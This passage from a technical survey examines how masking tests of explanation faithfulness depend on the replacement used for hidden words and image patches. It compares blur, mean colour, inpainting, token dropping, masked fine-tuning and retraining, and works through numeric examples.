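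Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's own remedy is to fill the gaps with an editor model, which chooses words meant to change the prediction. The tester hides the 10% of words that the heatmap ranks highest, and the editor replaces them. If the prediction holds, the tester hides another 10%, up to half the text. A better heatmap lets the editor change the prediction by replacing fewer words. On film-review sentences, the fine-tuned model changed its prediction after the editor replaced about 33% of the words when a simple gradient explainer ranked them, and about 45% when the ranking was random (cases that never changed count as 50%). On news topics, no explainer consistently beat random for the instruction-following model. The test measures how easily new words can overturn a prediction, not the effect of losing the old ones. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may exploit the model's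 shortcuts.

### Training the model on masked text

To make masked text familiar to the model, Hase and colleagues use what they call *counterfactual training*. Every training batch also contains a copy of each text with the same label but most of its tokens hidden at random. Test accuracy on intact texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared.

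Counterfactual training also changed the faithfulness scores. On a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness of LIME's rationales fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points. On sentence pairs, the ranking of two explainers reversed. Anchors, which searches for a set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction, had a sufficiency (lower is better) of 11.9 on ordinary models, against 20.0 for LIME. After the training, Anchors scored 31.0 and LIME 27.1. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs can strongly affect the scores. But the two sets of models may also rely on different words, because training on fragments teaches a model to predict from whatever words remain, so the change in scores may reflect both effects.

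Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) develop the idea further in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They point out that models like RoBERTa learn with only 12 or 15% of the tokens masked, while a full test masks anything from 0 to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no masks, probably also makes the model forget the mask token. Their *masked fine-tuning* leaves half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random.

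Madsen and colleagues tried masked fine-tuning with RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on intact text, though training took roughly twice as long and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial datasets. When every token was masked, models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common class, while models with masked fine-tuning matched that baseline. The researchers also ran a statistical test that compares the model's internal values for masked test inputs with those for masked validation data. They applied it separately to the masks that each explainer produced, because those masks aren't random. Only models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. The test can detect inputs that are unfamiliar to the model, but passing it doesn't prove that there are none.

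Once the model can handle masks, Madsen and colleagues test faithfulness by masking the top-ranked words, recomputing the heatmap on what remains, masking the next group, and comparing the resulting curve with the curve from masking random words. On film-review sentences, the area between the curves was 12.2% for a plain gradient explainer and 51.6% for "leave-one-out", which masks each word in turn and records how the score changes. Leave-one-out has an advantage in this test because it also builds its heatmap by masking words.

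An older remedy is to retrain the model after hiding the top-ranked words. Madsen and colleagues object that retraining takes a lot of computation, can leak the correct label through the pattern of masks, and tests a different model from the one in use. Their own method avoids the last problem only if the developer deploys the model that was fine-tuned with masking. An auditor who receives a finished classifier can't use the method without changing the classifier. *ICE* therefore leaves the model as it is and varies what replaces the hidden words.

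*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the requirement in its definition of faithfulness, so a test is valid only if the model's training covered the kind of change the tester makes. By that standard, most of the tests in the previous section are invalid, because they mask inputs to models that were not trained on masked inputs. The definition identifies the problem correctly, but it would rule out any masking test of most existing classifiers, including comparisons between explainers that may still be informative.

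If a model is robust to missing words, its score will fall less when words are masked. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found low faithfulness scores for RoBERTa on one dataset and argues that they reflected the model's robustness to missing words. It concludes that such scores can be used to compare explanations of one model, but not the interpretability of different models. The same caution applies to comparing a classifier before and after masked fine-tuning.

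### Keeping the same amount of text

Another approach, "soft" masking, hides words at random, with chances set by their heatmap scores. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the text when the tester measures sufficiency, and an 80% chance of being hidden when the tester measures comprehensiveness. The method aims to use the whole heatmap and avoid the abrupt cuts of a fixed budget.

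In January 2026, Huang and Chan showed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favors heatmaps with high scores overall. Suppose one heatmap gives "smell" 0.8 and the other five words of the meme 0.4 each. The test then keeps an average of 0.8 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.8 words. With a second heatmap that gives "smell" 0.64 and the others 0.16 each, it keeps only 1.44. Both heatmaps rank the words identically, but the first leaves the classifier almost twice as much text.

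The effect was large on long film reviews. The expected number of retained words ranged from 8 for one explainer to 80 for random scores. Random scores reached 0.132 on soft sufficiency, where higher is better. Only Huang and Chan's own explainer, Grad-ELLM, scored higher, at 0.138 with 62 words kept.

Their correction raises every score *sᵢ* in a heatmap of *m* words to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target share π:

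(*s*₁^α + *s*₂^α + … + *sₘ*^α) / *m* = π

In the meme example, the second heatmap's scores are the squares of the first's, so the two heatmaps get the same result at a target of 1.44 words out of six. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve.

With this correction, every explainer beat random scores on average for sufficiency on both language models Huang and Chan tested. On a film-review dataset, though, the explainers did better than random only when about half the words or more remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the explainers ranked the wrong words highest or the model needs more context, in which case even a good short rationale would score poorly.

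The comprehensiveness results are less clear. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but on one of them its lead over plain attention (0.919 against 0.768) came from a single dataset of yes/no questions. Scores on that dataset exceeded 2 because the measure divides by the effect of an empty input, which can be small. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55 and plain attention 0.57. Controlling the amount of text also doesn't make the masked input more natural, since the method still sets the hidden words' representations to zero.

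Tests with a fixed cutoff have a similar problem when explanations come in different forms, because the explanations can cover different numbers of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer passages. It sets a separate threshold for each text so that all three cover the same number of tokens.

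### What changes when an image joins the text

| | Text alone | Text with an image |
|---|---|---|
| Units | words or tokens | words plus patches, whose borders may cut through an object |
| Trained symbol for "absent" | the mask token, in models like BERT | often none for the image |
| Literal removal | leaves a shorter text | possible for words, while a hole in a picture usually needs a filling |
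| Human rationales | marked words or sentences | marks in both parts, and a rule for combinations |
| Rationale size | one number | one number per modality, or an exchange rate between words and patches |

If a classifier was trained with a mask token for words but not with the black squares that replace image patches, a fall in its score is easier to trust after masking the text than after masking the image. The difference between the two falls then partly reflects the replacements used. Masked fine-tuning could in principle make both kinds of masking familiar, but the training would have to include every mixture of masked text and masked image, with masks of realistic shapes. Masking the skunk meme according to its heatmap hides a connected block of patches, which may still be unfamiliar to a classifier trained with scattered patches masked.

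Text-only researchers also have a standard set of human rationales. DeYoung and colleagues collected seven datasets, with average text lengths from 16 to 4,761 tokens. Agreement between annotators, measured on six of the datasets, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The average length of the human rationales can serve as the masking budget. For a meme, the tester would need both a typical number of words and a typical area of the picture.

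Annotators also need a rule for marking evidence that lies in two places. In e-SNLI, one of the seven datasets, they must mark at least one word in each sentence if the two sentences contradict each other. A similar rule for memes would require a mark in the text and in the image whenever the insult depends on both. Even for text, marked evidence is often incomplete. Annotators may stop once they have enough to justify the label, and DeYoung and colleagues had to collect fuller rationales for parts of three datasets.

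### Text as evidence and text as the question

In a meme or a product post, the classifier judges the text and image together. If the tester hides a product's title, the task is still to name the category, but with less evidence. In visual question answering, the text defines the task. For example, the answer to "what colour is the car?" might be "red". Without "colour", the question becomes "what is the car?", and "red" is no longer a sensible answer. Its probability falls even though the picture still shows a red car and the model can still use it.

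Text-only research has the same distinction. Four of the datasets that Hase and colleagues used for their explanations pair a document with a question or claim. The researchers never hide any part of the question or claim, because it determines how the model should process the document. Similarly, the empty input in *ICE* keeps the instruction to the model and removes only the text to be classified.

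Tests on visual question answering often mask the question. Chefer and colleagues did so for LXMERT, whose accuracy fell much further without the top-ranked words than without the top-ranked image regions. Masking those words takes away the question the model has to answer, so the larger drop doesn't show that the model relies more on language than on vision. The text test can still compare two heatmaps of the question, since the model did use those words.

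An instruction such as "Is this meme hateful?" also sets the task, so it should stay out of the ranking.

Some words both set the task and supply evidence. In "what colour is the banana?", the word "banana" identifies the object in question and also makes "yellow" a likely answer. One partial check is to mask the whole image first and then mask "banana" as well. If the probability of "yellow" still falls, the word was contributing to the answer independently of the image.

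## Masking parts of an image: what each replacement removes and leaves

A tester can't delete a patch from an image file because every pixel must have a colour. *Convolutional networks*, an older type of image classifier, also need a value at every position because they slide small filters across the whole picture (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*). To hide the skunk, the tester therefore has to paint something over it, and the classifier processes the paint like any other part of the picture.

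Black is a popular choice because its pixel values are zero, and in a very simple model a zero input adds nothing to the score. Jain and colleagues object that black is still arbitrary if the model adds its own constants or the tester masks only part of the picture. Setting pixels to zero also doesn't always make them black. Many classifiers first subtract an average colour from every pixel, and a zero inserted after that step produces a dull grey, so two testers who both "set patches to zero" may be using different colours.

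### When the filler becomes evidence

Jain and colleagues measured the effect on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They blacked out more and more patches of 16 × 16 pixels and ran ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the results. With half of the patches black, the pattern of black squares itself shifted predictions towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Predictions also changed quickly when the researchers blacked out the least conspicuous patches first, and with 25% of the picture black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. Jain and colleagues call this effect *missingness bias*. The bias was similar when they filled the patches with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Blur reduced it but did not remove it.

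*Vision transformers*, which process a picture as a set of patch tokens, were much less affected, even by black squares. Most current text-and-image classifiers use vision transformers. The results for ResNet-50 matter more for older classifiers such as LXMERT, whose object detectors are usually convolutional.

### The replacements compared

| Replacement | What the tester computes | What survives | What it may add |
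|---|---|---|---|
| Black or zero | one fixed value for every pixel in the region | the outline of the region | a dark object, such as a screen |
| Mean colour | the average colour of the dataset or the picture | the outline of the region | a flat grey panel |
| Noise | a random value for each pixel | the outline of the region | a grainy texture with sharp contrasts |
| Gaussian blur | a weighted average of the pixels around each pixel | colour and layout, and with a light blur the object | a smooth area, as in a photo out of focus |
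| Inpainting | new background from a generative model | shadows, and whatever the generator can infer | new textures or objects |
| Dropped token | nothing; the patch's token is left out | the position of the gap | an unusually small set of tokens |

A black box can add content to an image as well as remove it. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an advertisement in which a boy on a sofa in a forest looks at a panda that has a laptop. When a black box covered the panda, a model described a large black rectangle and concluded that the boy was watching television. The slogan, which mentions "Internet + TV", was still visible and probably contributed to that conclusion.

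Chaturvedi and colleagues also masked random regions away from the relevant one. Across four older models, this changed 27% to 76% of answers, compared with 59% to 86% when they masked the relevant region. These rates are probably too high, because an answer counted as changed whenever its measured similarity to the original fell below 0.90, which would include some rewordings, and because the prompt for the final answer included a statement that the image was masked.

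Black squares also hide dark objects poorly. Most of a skunk's fur is black, and black squares barely change those pixels. They cover the white stripes, but if they follow the animal's outline, they leave a skunk-shaped silhouette on the grass.

A flat mean colour avoids the extreme contrast of black but has equally hard edges. Averaging each patch separately turns the hidden area into a mosaic that preserves its rough layout. Random noise preserves nothing of the region, but it adds grain that few photographs contain. Each random draw can give a different score, so the tester has to average over several draws.

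*Inpainting* produces the most natural picture. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, used it to find out when a model names an object from its surroundings alone. They replaced each object with plausible background generated by LaMa, an inpainting model. They kept only the 2,248 of 6,403 objects that all three of their models identified in the original image and failed to identify in the inpainted copy.

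Inpainting works better for removing whole objects than for the first steps of a deletion curve. If the tester hides a few scattered patches of the skunk, the inpainting model can use the visible fur and stripes to restore the hidden ones. If the tester hides the whole animal, the model will probably paint a lawn. The picture is realistic, but the lawn is new evidence, much like the roses in the benign confounder, because "smell" over freshly cut grass could be read as a sincere compliment.

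### Leaving the patch out

Testers do not need a filler for vision transformers, because the attention layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues remove the hidden patches' tokens before the first attention layer. They do this after the model has recorded each patch's position in its token, so the remaining patches keep their original positions.

With tokens dropped in this way, a small vision transformer, ViT-S, kept its original prediction for much longer than ResNet-50 did. When its prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. Jain and colleagues also removed the people from 21,634 photographs that contained other objects, and checked whether the models still identified the same objects. The transformer's predictions were again more stable.

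They also retrained both networks with half of the patches removed at random. Retraining changed ResNet-50's behaviour considerably but the transformer's hardly at all, which suggests that missing tokens did not disrupt the transformer much even before retraining.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias. It illustrates this with several masked images that vision transformers classify correctly but ResNet-50 misclassifies. Experiments by Jain and colleagues support the weaker conclusion that dropping tokens greatly reduces the bias. Those experiments used image classifiers that take no text input.

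Dropping tokens is harder in some text-and-image models. InternVL-3.5, one of the models that Schaumlöffel and colleagues study, merges each block of 2 × 2 patches into one token before passing it to the language model. Dropping a single patch leaves its block incomplete, so the merging step cannot run as designed. The tester has to drop whole blocks or use a filler instead.

### How much a blur leaves

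Blur as a replacement goes back to Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. Their explainer searches for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score fall sharply, so they had to define removal. They considered a constant colour, noise and blur, and preferred blur because the search could more easily exploit sharp colour contrasts with the other two. In one case it produced unnatural shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to find. A masking test involves no such search because the heatmap fixes what to hide, but a constant colour or noise still leaves hard edges in the image.

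A *Gaussian blur* replaces the colour *x*(*u*) of each pixel *u* with a weighted average of the colours around it:

blurred(*u*) = sum over all pixels *v* of *g*(*v* − *u*) × *x*(*v*)

*g*(*d*) = exp(−|*d*|² / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)

Here |*d*| is the distance in pixels, and σ sets how far the average reaches. Fine detail disappears first. If a pattern of light and dark repeats every *p* pixels, the share of its contrast that remains is exp(−2π²σ²/*p*²).

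Suppose the skunk meme is 336 pixels wide. The strokes of its printed caption repeat about every 10 pixels, the skunk's stripes every 40, and the contrast between the dark body and the grass has a scale of about 300. The formula then gives:

| σ in pixels | Strokes of the caption | Stripes | Dark body against grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 95% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 73% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 29% | 98% |
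| 30 | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 58% |

At σ = 5 the caption is illegible, but the animal is still recognisable as a skunk. At σ = 30 only a dark shape on a green background remains. That shape still carries information, so a classifier given the word "smell" with a dark, animal-sized shape on grass may give "mean" a higher score than it would with an empty lawn.

Fong and Vedaldi used a Gaussian blur with a maximum σ of 10 and described the result as significantly blurred. Jain and colleagues also used a σ of 10 but could still roughly tell the class of a completely blurred photograph. This may be because they averaged over a window of only 21 × 21 pixels, which cuts the Gaussian off at one σ on each side and reduces the effective σ to about 5.6.

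The effect of a blur also depends on the picture's size. Ky and colleagues apply a blur of radius 30 to the original picture, before preprocessing, which normally includes resizing. If "radius" means σ, as it does in the common Python library Pillow, shrinking a photograph from 1,000 pixels wide to 336 reduces σ to about 10. By the table, 29% of the contrast in the stripes would then survive instead of none. A test should therefore report σ as a share of the picture's width.

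*Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a trade-off between removing information and introducing artifacts, so a stronger blur is not always better. The paper notes that with a very large σ the picture resembles a single flat colour. Blur then has the same drawbacks as the mean colour. Even a moderate blur can raise the score. When Fong and Vedaldi masked a box around a truck's rear bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

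Heatmaps with values between 0 and 1 allow two kinds of partial blur. Fong and Vedaldi adjust σ separately for each pixel, so a half-masked pixel gets a weaker blur. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (2019) blurs the whole picture once and mixes the copy with the original:

masked picture = *M* × original + (1 − *M*) × blurred copy

With *M* = 0.5, the sharp picture shows through at half strength, so the skunk's stripes keep at least half of their contrast however strong the blur is. If *M* is always 0 or 1, as in most masking tests, the two methods give the same picture.

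Anyone who implements the first method should check the direction of the mask, because it differs between Fong and Vedaldi's formulas. A mask value of 1 keeps the pixel in the formulas for constant colour and noise, but it gives the strongest blur in the blur formula, which multiplies σ by the mask value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of removal-based explainers, repeats this blur formula.

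### What recent tests use

Four recent papers on models that take text and images start their insertion tests from different pictures:

| Test | Starting picture for insertion | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ky and colleagues | blurred copy, radius 30 | probability of the whole answer |
| *DEX-AR* | blurred copy, σ = 50 | perplexity, divided by that of the original picture |
| *GLIMPSE* | blurred copy, strength not given | log-likelihood of the response, rescaled |
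| *Saliency-R1* | blank canvas | log-likelihood of the response, rescaled |

Ky and colleagues blur image patches because an all-zero patch can take the model far from its training data and cause "erratic activations". Blurred patches keep their colours, but the padding tokens that replace words keep nothing of the original. The test therefore removes more from a hidden word than from a hidden patch. Integrated Gradients, one of the explainers they compare, adds up gradients along a path from an empty input, which for images is black, to the real one. Its heatmap explains the difference between the picture and black, while the test measures the difference between the picture and a blur.

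*DEX-AR* uses a different replacement in each of its two tests. Insertion starts from the blurred copy, while deletion replaces the top-ranked pixels with the dataset's mean colour. A fully masked image therefore still shows a blurred scene in the insertion test but is a single colour in the deletion test. Because the replacements differ, the areas under the two curves can't be converted into average comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a single replacement.

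The last two tests in the table, from *GLIMPSE* and *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), look more alike. Both rescale the log-likelihood so that the starting picture scores 0 and the original scores 1, and both report results at 5, 15 and 30% of the picture. *GLIMPSE* calls its starting picture blank when it discusses the results, but describes it as a blurred copy in its method.

Both papers report insertion scores for attention rollout. *GLIMPSE* averages the curve up to 30% and gets 0.13. *Saliency-R1* reports the value at 30%, the equivalent of 0.38 on one set of photographs and 0.24 on another. These figures cannot show whether rollout scores higher with a blank canvas than with a blurred one, because the papers also differ in their measures, pictures and models. *GLIMPSE* uses a model with 32 billion parameters, and *Saliency-R1* uses a 3-billion version from the same family.

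Rescaling does not remove the effect of the replacement. Suppose the skunk meme scores 0.90 for "mean" when intact, 0.50 with the whole picture blurred and 0.30 with it blank, and the text is left unchanged each time. Restoring the skunk patches brings the score to 0.80 in both tests. The rescaled result is (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75 for the blurred picture and (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.83 for the blank one. The results differ because the starting scores differ, even though the classifier, heatmap and final score are the same. Two explainers are comparable only if both are tested with the same replacement, and the choice of replacement can change which one scores better.

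### From a heatmap to hidden patches

Some explainers score single pixels, but the tester hides patches, so the tester has to combine the pixel scores within each patch. Jain and colleagues take the mean. Taking the maximum instead can reverse a ranking. Suppose that in a patch of 14 × 14 pixels, each pixel in one row along the skunk's outline scores 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.07 and the maximum is 1. A neighbouring patch of fur where every pixel scores 0.2 ranks above this patch by the mean but below it by the maximum.

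Regions that follow an object's outline also have to fit the patch grid. LLaVA-1.5 divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues select every patch that contains at least one pixel of the object. Jain and colleagues apply the same rule when they drop tokens. This rule covers the whole object but also hides some of the background. Selecting only patches that are at least half filled by the object would hide less background but leave parts of the object's edge visible.

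For classifiers that run an object detector first, the tester also has to decide which overlapping boxes to remove along with the skunk's. The usual measure of overlap, *intersection over union*, divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (2021) points out that a large box around a small target can score too low on this measure to be removed. It uses *intersection over target* instead, which divides the shared area by the area of the target alone.

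Suppose the skunk's box covers 6,000 pixels and lies entirely inside a lawn box of 60,000. Intersection over union is 6,000 / 60,000 = 0.10, below the threshold of 0.4 used to train the models in that paper, so the lawn box would stay. Intersection over target is 6,000 / 6,000 = 1, above the paper's threshold of 0.5, so the tester removes both boxes. This hides the skunk properly but also removes the lawn, so the fall in the score reflects the loss of both.

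### Hiding pixels or hiding tokens

The tester can change the pixels before the image encoder processes them, or replace the tokens that the encoder outputs. The encoder's attention layers have already passed information between patches by the time it outputs these tokens, so the token for a patch of grass beside the skunk may carry some information about the skunk.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced tokens after the encoder with an average token that they had computed from ImageNet pictures. They then asked each model to list the objects in the picture and counted how often it named the hidden one. In percent, the results were:

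| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| A random 16% | 56.4 | 63.9 | 83.0 |
| The object's tokens | 19.4 | 31.4 | 33.2 |
| The object's tokens and one ring around them | 11.3 | 15.1 | 23.7 |
| The object's tokens and two rings around them | 10.6 | 12.5 | 20.7 |

The models still named the object in 19 to 33% of cases after all of its own tokens were replaced. They were probably not mainly guessing from the scenery, because the researchers had excluded objects that the models could name from the inpainted picture. Replacing one more ring of tokens around the object lowered the figures by another 8 to 16 percentage points, far more than replacing random tokens did. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the essential information lies within the object's boundaries. The large first drop supports this, but the further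 drop suggests that the neighbouring tokens also hold some usable information about the object.

A correct heatmap can therefore receive too low a comprehensiveness score. If the heatmap marks the skunk and the tester replaces exactly those tokens, the classifier still recovers some information about the skunk from the grass tokens. Masking the pixels before the encoder prevents this, but the encoder then processes the filler. Dropping tokens before the first attention layer avoids both problems where the model allows it.

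Some models receive the same content twice. InternVL-3.5, for example, cuts a picture into detailed tiles and adds a small thumbnail of the whole. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced an object's tokens, the share of objects named fell by 9.5 percentage points if they replaced only those in the thumbnail, 6.6 if only those in the tiles, and 50.1 if both. A tester who hides the object in only one view would therefore wrongly conclude that it hardly matters. Masking the object's pixels in the original picture, before the model makes the two views, hides it in both.

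### Words printed in the picture

Memes add another duplicate because the classifier receives the caption as text tokens, and the same caption is usually printed across the picture. If the tester masks the token "smell", the letters remain in the image patches, and many current models can read them, as the slogan in the panda advertisement illustrates. Conversely, masking the patches that contain the caption leaves the text tokens intact.

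Suppose the classifier gives the meme a score of 0.90 for "mean". The score falls to 0.85 when "smell" is masked in the text, to 0.86 when the printed word is masked in the picture, and to 0.35 when both are masked. Masking one copy at a time gives "smell" a comprehensiveness (the drop in score) of 0.05 in the text and 0.04 in the picture, so a heatmap that marks the word looks wrong. Masking both copies gives a comprehensiveness of 0.55.

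To hide both, the tester can locate the printed words with text-recognition software, match each one to its token and mask the pair together. A black bar over "smell" can look like censorship, which may suggest an insult. A weak blur leaves large letters legible, but one strong enough to remove them may also smear the part of the skunk behind the caption. Inpainting over the letters keeps the rest of the picture intact, provided the inpainting model does not add new letters.

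The tester could instead remove the caption from every picture before the test begins. Each word would then appear only in the text input, which makes the scores easier to interpret. But the scores would reflect the classifier's behaviour only on pictures without captions, so the test would not show whether the classifier normally reads the caption from the image.

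## How the choice of image replacement changes which explanation wins

The same explainer can come first in a masking test with one replacement and near the bottom with another. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran deletion tests for more than 15 explainers on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet. The ranking changed considerably when they changed only the replacement and kept the classifier and heatmaps fixed. A researcher who wanted a particular explainer to win could therefore pick a replacement that favors it.

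The experiments used up to 11 replacements, including usual ones such as zero, an average or random colour, and noise. Others rearranged the image. One shuffled the hidden pixels across the whole image, and another shuffled them within a small area. Two more split the image into waves of light and dark and scrambled either the strengths of the waves or their positions. With nine of these replacements and 6,000 heatmaps for a vision transformer, deletion rankings were as unreliable as on the ResNet-50.

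### Why insertion looks steadier

Insertion rankings on the ResNet-50 changed much less, even across 11 replacements and 14,000 heatmaps. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. At each step of both tests, they measured how far the altered image was from the training data. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data.

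The shapes of the curves explain the difference. In a deletion test, the classifier's score usually falls quickly, so most of the area under the curve comes from the first steps, when the picture is nearly whole. In an insertion test, the score rises and stays high, so the area is spread over many steps in which much of the picture is still filler. Picard and colleagues conclude that explainers do best on insertion when they move the classifier away from the strange starting image in the fewest steps. The same explainers may do this with any filler, in which case the ranking would be stable but not necessarily correct.

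The 80% figure describes the whole area under the curve, but a ranking depends only on where the explainers' curves differ. Two explainers could have the same curve over the strange images and differ only near the end. The figure is a good reason to distrust insertion scores, but it does not show how much of any ranking is due to strange images. Insertion was also less stable on the vision transformer than on the ResNet-50.

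### An example with two pixels

The replacement matters even for very simple models. Picard and colleagues prove this for a linear model, which multiplies the value of each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Suppose a picture has two pixels and *b* is zero. Pixel A has a value of 0.2 and a weight of 3, and pixel B has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1. The score is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. The *plain gradient*, also known as saliency, ranks pixels by weight and puts A first. *Gradient times input* ranks them by weight times value, which is 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, and puts B first.

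If the tester replaces pixels with zero, hiding A lowers the score by 0.6 and hiding B lowers it by 0.9. The deletion test therefore favors gradient times input. Picard and colleagues show that this holds for any number of pixels. In a linear model, RISE, Integrated Gradients with a zero starting image, and occlusion (which hides one piece at a time) produce the same ranking as gradient times input.

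Suppose the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each hidden pixel. The noise averages 0.5, so the score changes by half the pixel's weight on average, which is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The pixels' own values no longer matter, and the plain gradient ranks the changes correctly. Both weights are positive, so the noise raises the score. Hiding A first gives scores of 3.0 and then 3.5, while hiding B first gives lower scores overall, 2.0 and then 3.5. Picard and colleagues therefore make a sign error when they state that the plain gradient gets the lowest deletion score. The plain gradient wins only if the test rewards larger changes regardless of direction.

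Their conclusion still holds, because an ordinary replacement can reverse the ranking without this problem. If *rᵢ* is the replacement value, hiding pixel *i* lowers the score by:

*wᵢ* × (*xᵢ* − *rᵢ*)

In classifiers where zero means the average colour, black is often about −2. Painting A black then lowers the score by 3 × 2.2 = 6.6, and painting B black lowers it by 1 × 2.9 = 2.9. The plain gradient therefore wins the ordinary deletion test when black is the replacement.

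| Replacement | Change when A is hidden | Change when B is hidden | Favored explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (average colour) | −0.6 | −0.9 | gradient times input |
| Added noise, on average | +1.5 | +0.5 | plain gradient, by size of change |
| Black (−2) | −6.6 | −2.9 | plain gradient |

The formula also predicts that explainers will score better when they use the same replacement as the test. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found that Shapley values for a ResNet-50 generally did score best when the replacements matched. But in their final comparison, even Shapley values with the worst-matching replacement scored 0.40, ahead of 0.35 for the best explainer of another kind.

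### Removing information without making the image strange

Picard and colleagues require a replacement to remove the information in the hidden region and keep the image in distribution. They measure removal by the fall in the classifier's *logits*, its class scores before conversion to probabilities. They measure how far the altered image is out of distribution by comparing the classifier's internal features for it with those for the training images and taking the distance to the nearest one.

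None of the existing replacements tested met both requirements. Those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. Many did not produce a neutral image even when they covered the whole picture, because the ResNet-50 still assigned some of these images to a class with high confidence.

Picard and colleagues' own replacement is an image made for one particular classifier. An optimiser searches for an image that brings the features just before the classifier's last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the last layer receives almost no information. To keep the image fairly natural, the optimiser treats it as a sum of waves, fixes their strengths at the dataset average and adjusts only their positions. The images made for nine classifiers looked very different from one another, so an image that gives one classifier almost no information may still give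 information to another.

The new replacement removed more information than existing ones while staying closer to the training data. However, its design helps it on both measures, because features near zero produce low logits and limit the distance to any training image whose own features are small. The optimiser works on a complete image, but a masking test mixes parts of that image with parts of a photograph, and the mixture may not be neutral. The method needs access to the classifier's internals, and the search may not find the best solution. A better trade-off between the two measures also doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of explainers is more accurate.

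Blücher and colleagues reach a different conclusion about inpainting. They hide random regions and measure how much of the original class's probability remains, reasoning that a reliable replacement lets the classifier keep using the visible part. Inpainting with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, scored highest, and its results were close to those of dropping tokens from a vision transformer.

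Picard and colleagues object that the probability may remain high because the generator has restored the hidden evidence. In their example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct heatmap marks the snow, the tester hides it, and the generator paints new snow, so the probability hardly falls. This objection is strongest for large backgrounds and repeated textures. A tester can't tell from the probability that remains after random masking whether the classifier copes well with gaps or the generator restored what was hidden.

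In Blücher and colleagues' experiments, the choice of replacement affected the remaining probability more than any other part of the set-up. Changing the replacement moved it by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. The model's training also made a difference. Two ResNet-50s with the same architecture responded differently to flat patches of colour, and the one trained on more heavily altered images had apparently learned to ignore them.

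### Retraining the classifier without the marked pixels

The tester can also keep the existing filler and train a classifier on images that contain it, rather than look for a better filler. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) call their version ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They compute a heatmap for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the heatmaps marked the useful evidence, the new network should be inaccurate.

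Their comparison with random masking is strong evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort ordinary masking tests. When 90% of pixels were replaced at random, the original ResNet-50 correctly classified only 0.5% of ImageNet photographs. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, compared with 76.68% on intact ones. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on images like these.

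The explainers also looked much worse after retraining. Three common methods, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, did no better than a random ranking and often did worse. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine heatmaps from several noisy copies of the image, did far better than random.

But the retrained network is a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a classifier recognises skunks by their stripes and ignores their tails. A faithful heatmap marks the stripes, and ROAR removes them from every picture. The retrained network can learn to use the tails instead, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful heatmap scores poorly. ROAR therefore measures whether the marked pixels carried information that the rest of the picture lacks, which depends on the data as much as on the original classifier.

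ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 explainers on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered datasets and five training runs on each. A tester who has only a finished classifier and a few memes can't use it.

### When the outline gives away the class

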